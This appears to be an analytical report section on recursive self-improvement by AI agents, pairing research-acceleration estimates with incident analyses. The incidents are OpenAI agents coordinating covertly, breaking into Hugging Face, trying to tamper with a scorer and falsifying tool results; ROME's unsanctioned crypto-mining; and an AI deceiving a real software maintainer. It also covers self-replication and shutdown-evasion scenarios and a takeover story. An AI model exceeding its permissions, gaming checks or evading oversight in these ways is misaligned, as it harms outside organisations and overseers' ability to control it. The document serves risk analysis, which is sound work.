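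One estimate of the actual increase comes from comparing two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% a point, so the strength of the whole loop is a little under 0.6.

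Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they believe the effect of each point is rising. In a note for METR (2026), a non-profit that assesses risks from AI, two of them call the calibration very loose. They discuss many possible bottlenecks but don't find the evidence for any overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

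METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides newer evidence. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal test scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain this, and they tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

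The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Many of the tests have clear right answers, so progress on less well-defined work may be slower.

Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Salvaggio points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the details could speed up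 other developers. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to know by how much.

Even if progress has doubled in speed, the loop gain may still be below one. Burtsev shows that AI can speed up research considerably while R stays below one throughout. In one of his illustrative scenarios, this brings human-level AI forward by 2.7 years. Anthropic's training compute was also still growing, whereas Cunningham and colleagues ask what would happen if compute were not growing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes that threshold as AI speeding up research enough to fit two years of progress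 into one. Because the threshold measures speed, a company could cross it with a loop that would die out if the company's spending stopped growing.

### Productivity, code and progress

Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that each engineer's daily output of finished code rose about eightfold between 2024 and mid-2026. Both increases are much larger than the doubling in the speed of progress.

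One explanation, from Linch (2026) in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, is that progress also depends on computing power and data, which AI assistance doesn't directly increase, so doubling overall progress requires research work to speed up by far more than double. Cunningham and colleagues use a rule that makes this easier to calculate. Under certain assumptions, each input's weight equals its share of spending. If researchers account for a third of spending, making them 12 times as productive multiplies total research effort by the cube root of 12, or about 2.3. The same rule would reduce the 9% gain per point to about 3%, a fifth of what the loop needs.

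The latest doubling in reported productivity moves the estimate in the opposite direction. If staff went from 6 times to 12 times as productive while the models improved by fewer than 4.5 points, the gain was above 15% a point before any adjustment for the researchers' share. If the reports were accurate, this would matter a great deal, but they come from informal polls and interviews.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports a survey that asked the company's researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff. If a team's output is proportional to its size, a researcher with agents does as much as about 1.7 researchers without them (1/0.6). The two companies have different models and asked different questions, but the gap between 1.7 and 12 shows how much the answer depends on the wording.

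OpenAI also measured how often its agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. But the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, 35% of tasks launching them, and only 25% of tasks writing code to run finished models. If a project needed one task of each kind and the chances were independent, an agent would complete all three without help about 7% of the time. People therefore still determine the pace of much of the work, as OpenAI acknowledges.

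These figures make it likely that the loop in AI research has strengthened during 2026, but they don't establish that it has passed the threshold of one. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggests that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. This assumes that people's share of the work will keep shrinking at the recent rate without computing power becoming the bottleneck.

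### Why one agent is not a laboratory

Burtsev treats self-improvement as a property of a whole research system, which includes the models, the researchers, the computing power, the tests and the organisations that train and release new versions. The greenhouse agent has almost none of these. If it finds a better way to predict blight, the next language model improves only if the developer learns of the method and uses it in training. Otherwise, χ in Burtsev's formula is close to zero, and so is R.

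The research loop also depends on a different skill, improving algorithms, and Cunningham and colleagues show that this skill could accelerate while other abilities do not. A laboratory's AI might therefore get rapidly better at making training cheaper without getting any better at growing tomatoes.

The greenhouse agent has smaller loops of its own, through its notes, tools and sensors. These can run faster than a laboratory's, since rewriting a note takes seconds while training a new model takes months. Their gains may also run out sooner. In experiments by Hebbar and colleagues, the gains from rewriting the software around a model levelled off on all three tasks. A deployed agent's loop gain has to be measured on that agent, with its actual permissions and budget.

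A deployed agent can still benefit from a laboratory's progress, and this can make its own loop look stronger than it is. Suppose the greenhouse agent has a loop gain of 0.6, and each season the developer installs a better model that adds 4 tonnes to the harvest. Each season's gain is then 4 tonnes plus 0.6 times the previous season's gain. The gain settles at 10 tonnes while the harvest is well below its ceiling. The company would see large, steady gains and might conclude that the agent was sustaining its own improvement. If the developer stopped sending new models, the gains would fall to 6 tonnes, then 3.6, then 2.2. The company could test this by keeping the same model for a few seasons and checking whether the gains shrink.

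## What agents given narrow tasks have done

The best-documented cases in which agents widened their own access were accidents. Investigators reconstructed them from logs afterwards, and each investigation examined different details. The cases are easier to compare if we ask of each one what the task was, whether the agent widened its inputs or outputs in a way nobody had requested, whether this made it more capable afterwards, and what stopped it.

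### A spreadsheet and a missing file

On 8 May 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. The agent couldn't open them because it had no internet access, though OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. According to OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face incident, the agent reasoned at length and then tried to reach the internet by attacking Artifactory, an internal service that supplied agents with software packages. The attack failed, but it left a file in the service.

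Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file it could not reach. It guessed an agent elsewhere might have the file, so it left a note in Artifactory asking for a copy. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, some of them had got onto the internet, partly by sharing what they knew.

Another agent in training had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make the post show a particular update time. The site had no setting for this, so the agent explored its surroundings, took full control of the computer it was using, and changed the time. Training rewarded it for succeeding.

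None of these tasks involved hacking, so they are closer to the greenhouse agent's work than the better-known incident that followed was. In each case the agent lacked one input or one control and went looking for it. The missing file was very valuable to an agent that could not finish without it, as we would expect from premise 2.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test called ExploitGym. The test measures how well an agent can exploit a software flaw, which the agent proves by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. Each agent had a narrow goal: to retrieve one flag using one specified flaw and a limited amount of reasoning. Under its instructions, using any other method would count as failure.

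From 7 July, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of these agents. It meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. It had also switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents in the later attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

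METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what the agents did. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found it could leave messages in Artifactory and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

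The agents soon got easier internet access through someone else's cloud computer. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online, and shared them. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and by the afternoon another could run its own programs there. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours joined in, and about 700 agents took part in total.

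According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of a machine to administrator-level access to several groups of machines, which is far more access than anyone needs to retrieve one flag.

### What the agents were looking for

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and received full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts to confirm they had used the permitted method, which OpenAI had not set it up to do.

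Most of the agents' later actions were attempts to get past a check that did not exist. Some agents tried to replace their target software with a version that was easier to attack. Others looked for ways to alter their own records or interfere with the scoring. They treated Hugging Face's private data as a possible source of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked.

METR's investigators used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

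| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or computing systems that the agents could share | 66 |
| Exploration in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and warn that it often interpreted the agents' behaviour charitably.

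OpenAI instead says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Fortune (2026) had given a similar explanation in July, and quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was finding out what it could do. METR's explanation fits the July attack better, because many of the agents already had the flag and were confident that their task had no legitimate solution to steal. OpenAI's explanation fits the agents that looked for missing files in May.

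On either account, the agents sought data because they expected it to raise their scores. An agent judges the value of information by what it already believes, so a false belief about the scorer could make useless data seem very valuable. The agents' objective had a clear end, but they were unsure whether they had reached it. Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips keeps checking its count for the same reason.

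### How much more capable they became

The message board gave the agents a shared memory that outlasted individual runs. One agent passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then assigned work to hundreds of others. They shared tools, divided up jobs and developed rules for stopping one another from interfering with shared equipment.

METR concludes that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. For example, the group learned part of the command that started the scorer. A normal agent can never observe this command because its run ends when it submits an answer, so some agents left behind programs that would report to the board after they had finished. At least 96 transcripts also contained tool results that the agents had falsified, though the investigators found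 only small tests of falsification and no case in which an agent used it to pass its task.

These agents added to their memory, tools and computing power, which are three of the eight things an agent can change about itself. None changed its own weights. They never found the general method of fooling the scorer that they were looking for, so their wider access did not improve their results on the test in the period METR studied. The additions mostly helped them gain further access.

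OpenAI's training may have made some of the gains permanent. On 6 July, after an earlier group of agents had overloaded Artifactory, OpenAI replaced it with a copy that contained none of their messages. New agents had a message board running again by 8 July. Deleting the messages had not undone the research model's training, which took place while the earlier boards existed and rewarded agents for improvised communication. OpenAI thinks this training probably made it easier for later agents to come up with the idea of a message board.

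If that explanation is right, OpenAI's training process was part of the self-improvement loop. Agents found an unapproved channel, some did better because of it, and training changed the weights of the model that later agents used. No agent had to plan this or have self-improvement as a goal. The loop depended on OpenAI continuing to train the model without noticing that it was rewarding use of the channel.

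### What ended the attack

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators. The investigators do not know why, but they think an outside process probably shut the agents down, since the agents had not discussed running out of budget at that time. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July.

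OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several earlier warnings and failed to act on others. On 27 June, for example, OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity on the internal network to ExploitGym agents using a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test.

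Many agents recognised that they had gone beyond their task but continued. One wrote that its user had authorised only the target server and "not HF infra". A few refused to take part or limited what they did. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried to.

### Alibaba's ROME

A similar incident occurred while Alibaba was training ROME, a language model for programming and other computer tasks, but the evidence is much thinner. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that describes ROME, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of the traffic was an attempt to reach internal systems, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

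The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder. When the alerts kept recurring, they compared the times with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions that caused the traffic. It had opened a remote connection to an outside computer and used some of the team's graphics processors for cryptocurrency mining. Its instructions did not include either action, and its tasks did not require them.

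ROME widened its outputs by opening the outside connection. It mined on processors the team had already provided, so it gained no computing power, and the mining took those processors away from training. The money from mining could have helped the agent only if it could spend that money on its task, and there is no sign that it could.

The paper calls these actions "instrumental side effects", but they fit the usual meaning of "instrumental" poorly. ROME may instead have picked up a familiar pattern from text, since human intruders often use other people's servers for mining. If training rewarded whole attempts, it could also have reinforced mining by accident whenever the agent went on to complete its task. Both explanations are guesses, because the paper quotes none of the agent's reasoning and doesn't give the number of affected runs.

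The firewall revealed the behaviour but did not prevent it from recurring. The team then assembled training data about security and staying within limits.

### AISI's 122 runs

Two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, was testing agents on cybersecurity challenges. Between 25 and 28 July, some of them acted against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open access to the internet and some safety filters switched off.

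Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI examined 122 runs by seven models and found 19 actions outside the intended scope, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only other model involved according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, took the other two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get a software project's maintainer to accept its code. AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without a specific instruction to do so. The maintainer rejected the code. According to the technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), AISI knows of no harm outside the test.

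This was an attempt to widen the agent's outputs through a person, who stopped it by refusing. After its monitoring picked up unusual network traffic, AISI declared an incident and ended the tests, which stopped the other attempts. The agents do not appear to have become more capable, since their attempts failed.

AISI accepts that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour. Out-Law reports that the institute identified five possible contributing factors. For instance, it had deliberately given the agents internet access but had not told them what they were forbidden to do there. An agent might therefore assume that everything it encountered, including the maintainer, was part of the exercise. Its actions would be harder to excuse if it had known that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test.

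### Faulty tasks and unclear permission

An obvious explanation for the Hugging Face attack is that the test was broken. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

Impossible tasks clearly made the behaviour more likely, but they don't explain why an agent would attack another company when it could report that the task was impossible. The test was at fault for setting them, but deployed agents will also meet dead links, missing files and instructions that nobody can carry out. The greenhouse agent would be in much the same position if it had to reach 104 tonnes in a season when disease had already destroyed half the crop. So there is little reason to think the behaviour will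 occur only in tests.

In the Hugging Face case, the instructions specified the permitted method and many agents said that the attack was out of scope, so confusion about permission explains less than it does in AISI's case. There was still some confusion about who could change those limits, and agents often treated the message board as an authority. One agent with access to an email account asked the others whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. Another said no because this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access, and the first agent obeyed.

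That refusal is odd, because the agents were breaking into a company's servers. An agent that cared only about its score would have sent the e-mail if it expected the benefit to outweigh the risk. The agents had apparently kept some limits from their training and lost or overridden others, and the limits they kept did not correspond to how serious the harm was.

### Calculation and habit

A reader who commented on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the investigators, suggested that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so. Some of the transcripts support this instrumental explanation well.

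One agent had prepared a program that might have let it tamper with the scoring. The flag it already had was very likely correct, so it estimated that tampering would help in less than 5% of cases. It dropped the plan after estimating that tampering might also carry a more than 20% risk of ruining its attempt. An agent that sought access for its own sake would have had no reason to make this comparison. The agent that coordinated much of the early work also seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once others found no connection to the software it was trying to attack, although its run ended soon afterwards.

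Other behaviour fits this reading less well. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something interesting. Some also risked their own tasks to get information that only other agents could use. Agents that believed they had already failed risked little by volunteering, but doing so could not improve their own scores. METR found agents that wanted to help their "peers" or obey the "collective", although they had no instructions to help one another.

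Training better explains this part of the behaviour. OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official tool, and thinks the habit spread to unofficial channels. In one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents probed their surroundings beyond the permitted limits more often as training continued, and some of this probing had earned rewards. The more serious kinds of unapproved communication also became more frequent.

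Habit and calculation can combine when training gives an agent the habit of searching for hidden routes on difficult tasks, and the agent then compares the routes it finds by how much they would help. If the behaviour is mainly calculation, removing the benefit should stop it. An agent acting mainly from habit may keep probing even when it has nothing to gain, as ROME perhaps did, and developers would have to change its training.

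### How often it happens

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. These incidents show that the behaviour has happened repeatedly, but not how often it happens, because nobody knows how many similar agents stayed within their limits.

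In the Hugging Face case, if OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the message board were at most about 6% of them. But the agents did not act independently, because once one had started the board, others could easily join. One agent's rare discovery therefore changed what hundreds of others did. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part.

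AISI's tests give a more direct figure of 10 runs in 122, or 8%, but nearly all the actions came from one model. The clean results for five of the models are limited evidence that they rarely misbehave, because each model had only about 17 runs if AISI divided them evenly. A model that misbehaved in 16% of its runs would have about a 5% chance of completing 17 without an incident.

After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems outside its ExploitGym task, first with the simple instructions OpenAI uses for research and then with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. In preliminary results, the rate was more than 100 times lower with the commercial setup. This suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on how a company sets up its agents, and not only on the model's weights, which matters when applying these incidents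 to ordinary use.

However, the comparison changed both the instructions and the software, so it can't show which made the difference. OpenAI also does not give the underlying rates. If the original rate were 5%, a hundredfold reduction would leave misbehavior in 1 run in 2,000, so a company running 20,000 agents could still expect about ten to misbehave.

None of these comparisons varied whether the extra access would help. A better test would give the greenhouse agent the same forecasting task hundreds of times, with a second greenhouse's folder accessible in every run. In half of the runs, the logs in the folder would improve its forecasts. In the other half, the logs would be random numbers, and the agent would be told so. In half of the runs in each group, the agent would also have an explicit rule against opening the folder.

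An agent that opened the folder only when the logs were useful would be following an instrumental goal. If it opened useful and useless folders equally often, habit or curiosity would be a more likely explanation. If it stopped as soon as it was given a rule, the main problem would be unclear permission. Every task would be possible to complete, so a faulty test could not explain the results.

While working on limited tasks, some agents widened their access in ways nobody had requested, which establishes the weak conclusion for those agents. The incidents also support premises 1 to 3 for them, at least under test conditions. Support for the self-improvement step is weaker, since the agents built tools and shared what they learned but left any changes to their weights to the developer. All of this happened in software. Mythos 5 came closest to acting through people when it tried, unsuccessfully,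 to persuade a maintainer.

| Case | Task | Wider inputs or outputs | More capable afterwards | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training, May 2026 | Complete a spreadsheet; use a protein file | Both: messages to other agents, then internet access | Yes, through shared information and perhaps through training | Nothing at first; OpenAI took the shared service offline in July |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Retrieve one flag by a specified method | Both: private data, credentials and control of outside machines | Yes in tools and access, but they never found a way to fool the scorer | Many runs ended for unknown reasons, then Hugging Face cut off access |
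| ROME, 2025 | Programming and computer tasks in training | Outputs: a connection to an outside computer; it also tried to reach internal systems | No evidence | A firewall exposed it, and the team prepared new safety training |
| AISI, July 2026 | Solve cybersecurity challenges | Tried to widen outputs through real people and organisations | No, because the attempts failed | The maintainer refused, and AISI ended the tests |

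## How likely the whole loop is under realistic conditions

All of those incidents ended, usually because a person or a security system intervened. The strong conclusion requires premise 6 to be true on every turn, which means that permissions, costs and detection never stop the loop. If these barriers had a 20% chance of stopping the greenhouse agent on each turn, it would complete ten turns only about 11% of the time.

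### Permissions and isolation

If the second greenhouse's folder is closed to the agent's account, the agent can read the logs only by breaking in. AISI tested current models' ability to do this on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted weaknesses. Each agent started on a machine connected to the network, without a login, and had to take control of the research department's Windows systems. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

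The conditions favoured the agents. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one Windows protection, and there were no human defenders. A fault in the router also let the agents disguise their connections as internal traffic. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team.

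Even so, the folder permissions in an ordinary company are probably weaker than Zero Energy's defences. The test can't show whether an agent would try to get past them, because AISI told the models to break in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) is more relevant, because AISI asked Astra only to complete a security evaluation. Language models simulated everything Astra encountered. Astra attacked targets outside its task, more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. Still, Astra was both better than Sol at breaking in and more likely to go beyond its task, so this barrier may be less likely to stop more capable models.

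### The price of computing

Breaking into a network has become cheap. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At an invented price of $1,500 a tonne, 4 extra tonnes of tomatoes would be worth $6,000, so data that raised the harvest by that much would easily cover the cost of the break-in.

Sustained research costs far more. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for its researchers' spending on coding agents, at outside customers' prices. The median researcher used about $1,500 a day in September and $2,400 a day in October, and spending among the top tenth of users reached about $23,000 a day. At the median October rate, the greenhouse agent would spend its $6,000 in two and a half days.

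The cost of computing does little to stop an agent from widening its access once, but it is a much stronger barrier to repeated self-improvement, unless the improvements are as cheap as a note or a small program. An agent could avoid paying by running on other people's computers.

### Copying a model to other machines

A model that copied itself to machines outside its company's control would not need the company's budget and would be harder to shut down. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes tests of parts of this process at Anthropic. A model with 9 billion weights got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. In a simplified test of the whole process, GLM-5.2, a much larger model whose weights are public, could complete every step.

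Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* explains that the experiment fell far short of real self-replication. GLM-5.2 spread among eight simulated Android devices that the researchers had deliberately left open, reaching all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But it installed a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. GLM-5.2 itself has 744 billion weights, takes up more than a terabyte and ran on a separate server throughout.

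Cheap devices are also very slow. The researchers ran a model with about 26 billion weights across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that rate, they would take about six years to produce the 73.1 million tokens that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used. This estimate is too high, since many of those tokens were probably input, which a model processes faster than it produces output.

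Models that can complete the process are currently too big for cheap devices, and smaller models make too many mistakes. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They think self-replicating models could follow soon afterwards and double in number every few days. If the number of copies doubled every three days, one copy would become about a million in 60 days. Defenders would have several weeks to respond, but there would be no central machine to switch off.

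Most companies that rent a model do not hold its weights, so their agents would have to break into the developer's systems to copy them. TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* describes another route, in which an agent uses stolen credentials to run more copies through a commercial provider. The provider could stop those copies by closing the accounts, a form of central control that would be lost if the agent copied the weights.

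### Reliability over long tasks

Several turns of the loop add up to a long task, and agents often fail at long tasks. METR measures this with a 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines by how long people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. If failures came at a constant rate, a model with horizon h would complete a task of length t with a probability of:

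P = 0.5^(t/h)

With a horizon of 16 hours, an agent would complete a turn that takes a person 80 hours only once in 32 attempts.

Real agents may do better than this formula implies. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. Under the formula, they should succeed on about 21% (0.46²) of tasks twice as long, but they succeeded on 35%. The agents may recover from some of their mistakes, or staff may give them long tasks that suit them.

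On METR's original chart, the time horizon doubled about every four months. METR's newer tests add longer and more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. The models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. This is a serious weakness for a self-improving agent, which must decide which changes are worth trying before any test can score them.

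Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. One reason is that models cheat on tests. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the estimated time horizon depended heavily on how the testers detected and scored cheating. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting this as a failure is reasonable if the aim is to measure honest work, but the resulting score will underestimate the model's ability to get round barriers.

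The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on these charts greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real work. He points to data from inside OpenAI and Google, where tasks are messier than in benchmarks. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. This is good evidence against forecasts that agents will soon do years of research alone, but weaker evidence about whether they can widen their access, because an agent can tell at once, without much judgement, whether a password works.

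Low reliability is also a weak barrier if an agent can keep trying. Suppose a break-in works one time in ten. In 20 attempts, the agent has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. But if the company notices half of the failed attempts, and shuts the agent down the first time it notices one, the agent's chance of succeeding is at most about 18%, no matter how many attempts it would make.

### Detection and shutdown

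Noticing a problem can take much longer than stopping it. In July 2026, AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents had begun acting against outside targets three days earlier. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until a week after it ended.

An agent that spreads quickly is easier to notice. TechRadar reports that a self-replicating model would have to send files of several gigabytes to each new device, and that the devices running it would exchange unusual traffic. It could spread more slowly to avoid attention, but that would give defenders more time to find it and close the weaknesses it uses.

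*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure analysis published in October 2026 (Sienicki and Sienicki), examines what an off switch requires. People must identify the dangerous activity in time, reach the parts that matter, and stop them without creating a greater hazard. If the greenhouse agent runs the heating in January, switching it off could kill the crop. A manager with no simple thermostat to fall back on might leave the agent running while someone investigates. The company's dependence on the agent would be enough to delay the shutdown, even if the agent did not resist.

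A shutdown may also come too late. If the agent has already ordered parts or sent instructions to another company's software, those orders and instructions can still take effect. Sienicki and Sienicki note that automatic limits can help because they act before anyone understands the problem. For example, a spending cap on the greenhouse agent's account would block an unusually large order even at midnight.

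### Machines and people

The need for physical equipment and human help does little to limit an agent's access to data, since it can read a folder, rent a server or copy a model without a robot, but it does more to limit physical action. An agent with a thousand stolen computers still needs connected equipment or willing people to pick a tomato, and robots that learn from practice still need people to reset the scene. A model running on TV boxes would also depend on their owners to leave them plugged in. This barrier is therefore likely to last longer than the others, although companies weaken it whenever they connect another machine.

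### The steps of "Agentic Mess"

*Agentic Mess (A Failure Story)*, by von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues (2023), describes an imagined scenario showing how an agent with a harmless objective could overcome all of the barriers. The agent's goal is to maximise its average score on benchmarks such as chess, mathematics and describing pictures. It can rewrite its scaffold, and its developers include a routine to prevent it from running copies of itself.

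The table gives the main steps in order. "Tests" includes training and evaluations, even if the agents affected real companies.

| Step in the story | What has happened so far |
|---|---|
| Developers connect many specialised agents that give one another tasks | Observed in deployment, at least in part |
| A small group builds an agent that rewrites its scaffold to raise its scores | Observed only in tests |
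| Its scores jump when it gets access to other agents and better models, then rise slowly | Similar gains observed only in tests, where they had other possible causes |
| It treats the routine against copying as a bug and finds a way round it | Observed only in tests, with other safeguards |
| Copies spread to outside servers | Observed only in tests, on machines that researchers had prepared |
| People delete many copies, and those that are hardest to find survive and multiply | Not observed |
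| Agents break into servers and persuade people to host them | Break-ins and deception observed only in tests |
| Agents copy whole language models as a precaution, and bribe or threaten operators | Observed only in tests, and only in part |
| Some agents cooperate, while most fight over computing power | Cooperation observed only in tests; the fight not observed |
| Online services, finance and supply chains fail | Not observed |
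| One agent helps to restore them and ends up controlling most infrastructure | Not observed |
| It controls all large language models and changes how they work | Not observed |

The table makes the story look closer to reality than it is, because the steps observed in tests involved different agents under different conditions. For example, the agent that removed a safeguard in the Darwin Gödel Machine did not spread to other computers. The researchers who studied spreading left the devices open for GLM-5.2.

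Much of the scenario depends on the sixth step, in which copies survive people's attempts to delete them. Suppose each copy makes three more before it stops running, and defenders delete 80% of the new ones. Each copy then leaves 0.6 successors on average, and the population dies out. If a variant is harder to find, so that defenders delete only 60%, each copy leaves 1.2 and the population grows. No agent has to plan this, because deletion leaves behind the variants that are harder to find. But such a variant has to appear before defenders have deleted all the other copies, and it has to stay hard to find as they improve their methods.

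Von Wendt and colleagues say their story assumes that open-source agents become successful, that no leading company builds a general AI first, and that self-improvement based on language models can take an agent as far as copying itself. They admit that the last assumption is speculative, and they do not present the story as a prediction.

In a comment on the story, Kokotajlo wrote that the best systems would probably always be in large laboratories, and that the open-source models of the time were not clever enough to start such a process. He still thought the story "not completely implausible". Von Wendt agreed and said the group had chosen an open-source setting because few people had described one in detail, not because it was the most likely.

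Later events partly support Kokotajlo. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased OpenAI model. A laboratory also has the weights, computing power and training runs that a hobbyist lacks. But GLM-5.2's weights are public, so his remark about the limits of open models is less reassuring than it was in 2023. If the loop is most likely to begin in a laboratory, the greenhouse company's precautions matter less than those of the company that trains its model.

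### Multiplying the premises

A common way to estimate the chance of a long sequence is to give each step a probability and multiply them. If the six premises were independent and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be about 1.6%. At 70% each, it would be about 12%, and at 90%, about 53%. These figures illustrate the method and are not forecasts.

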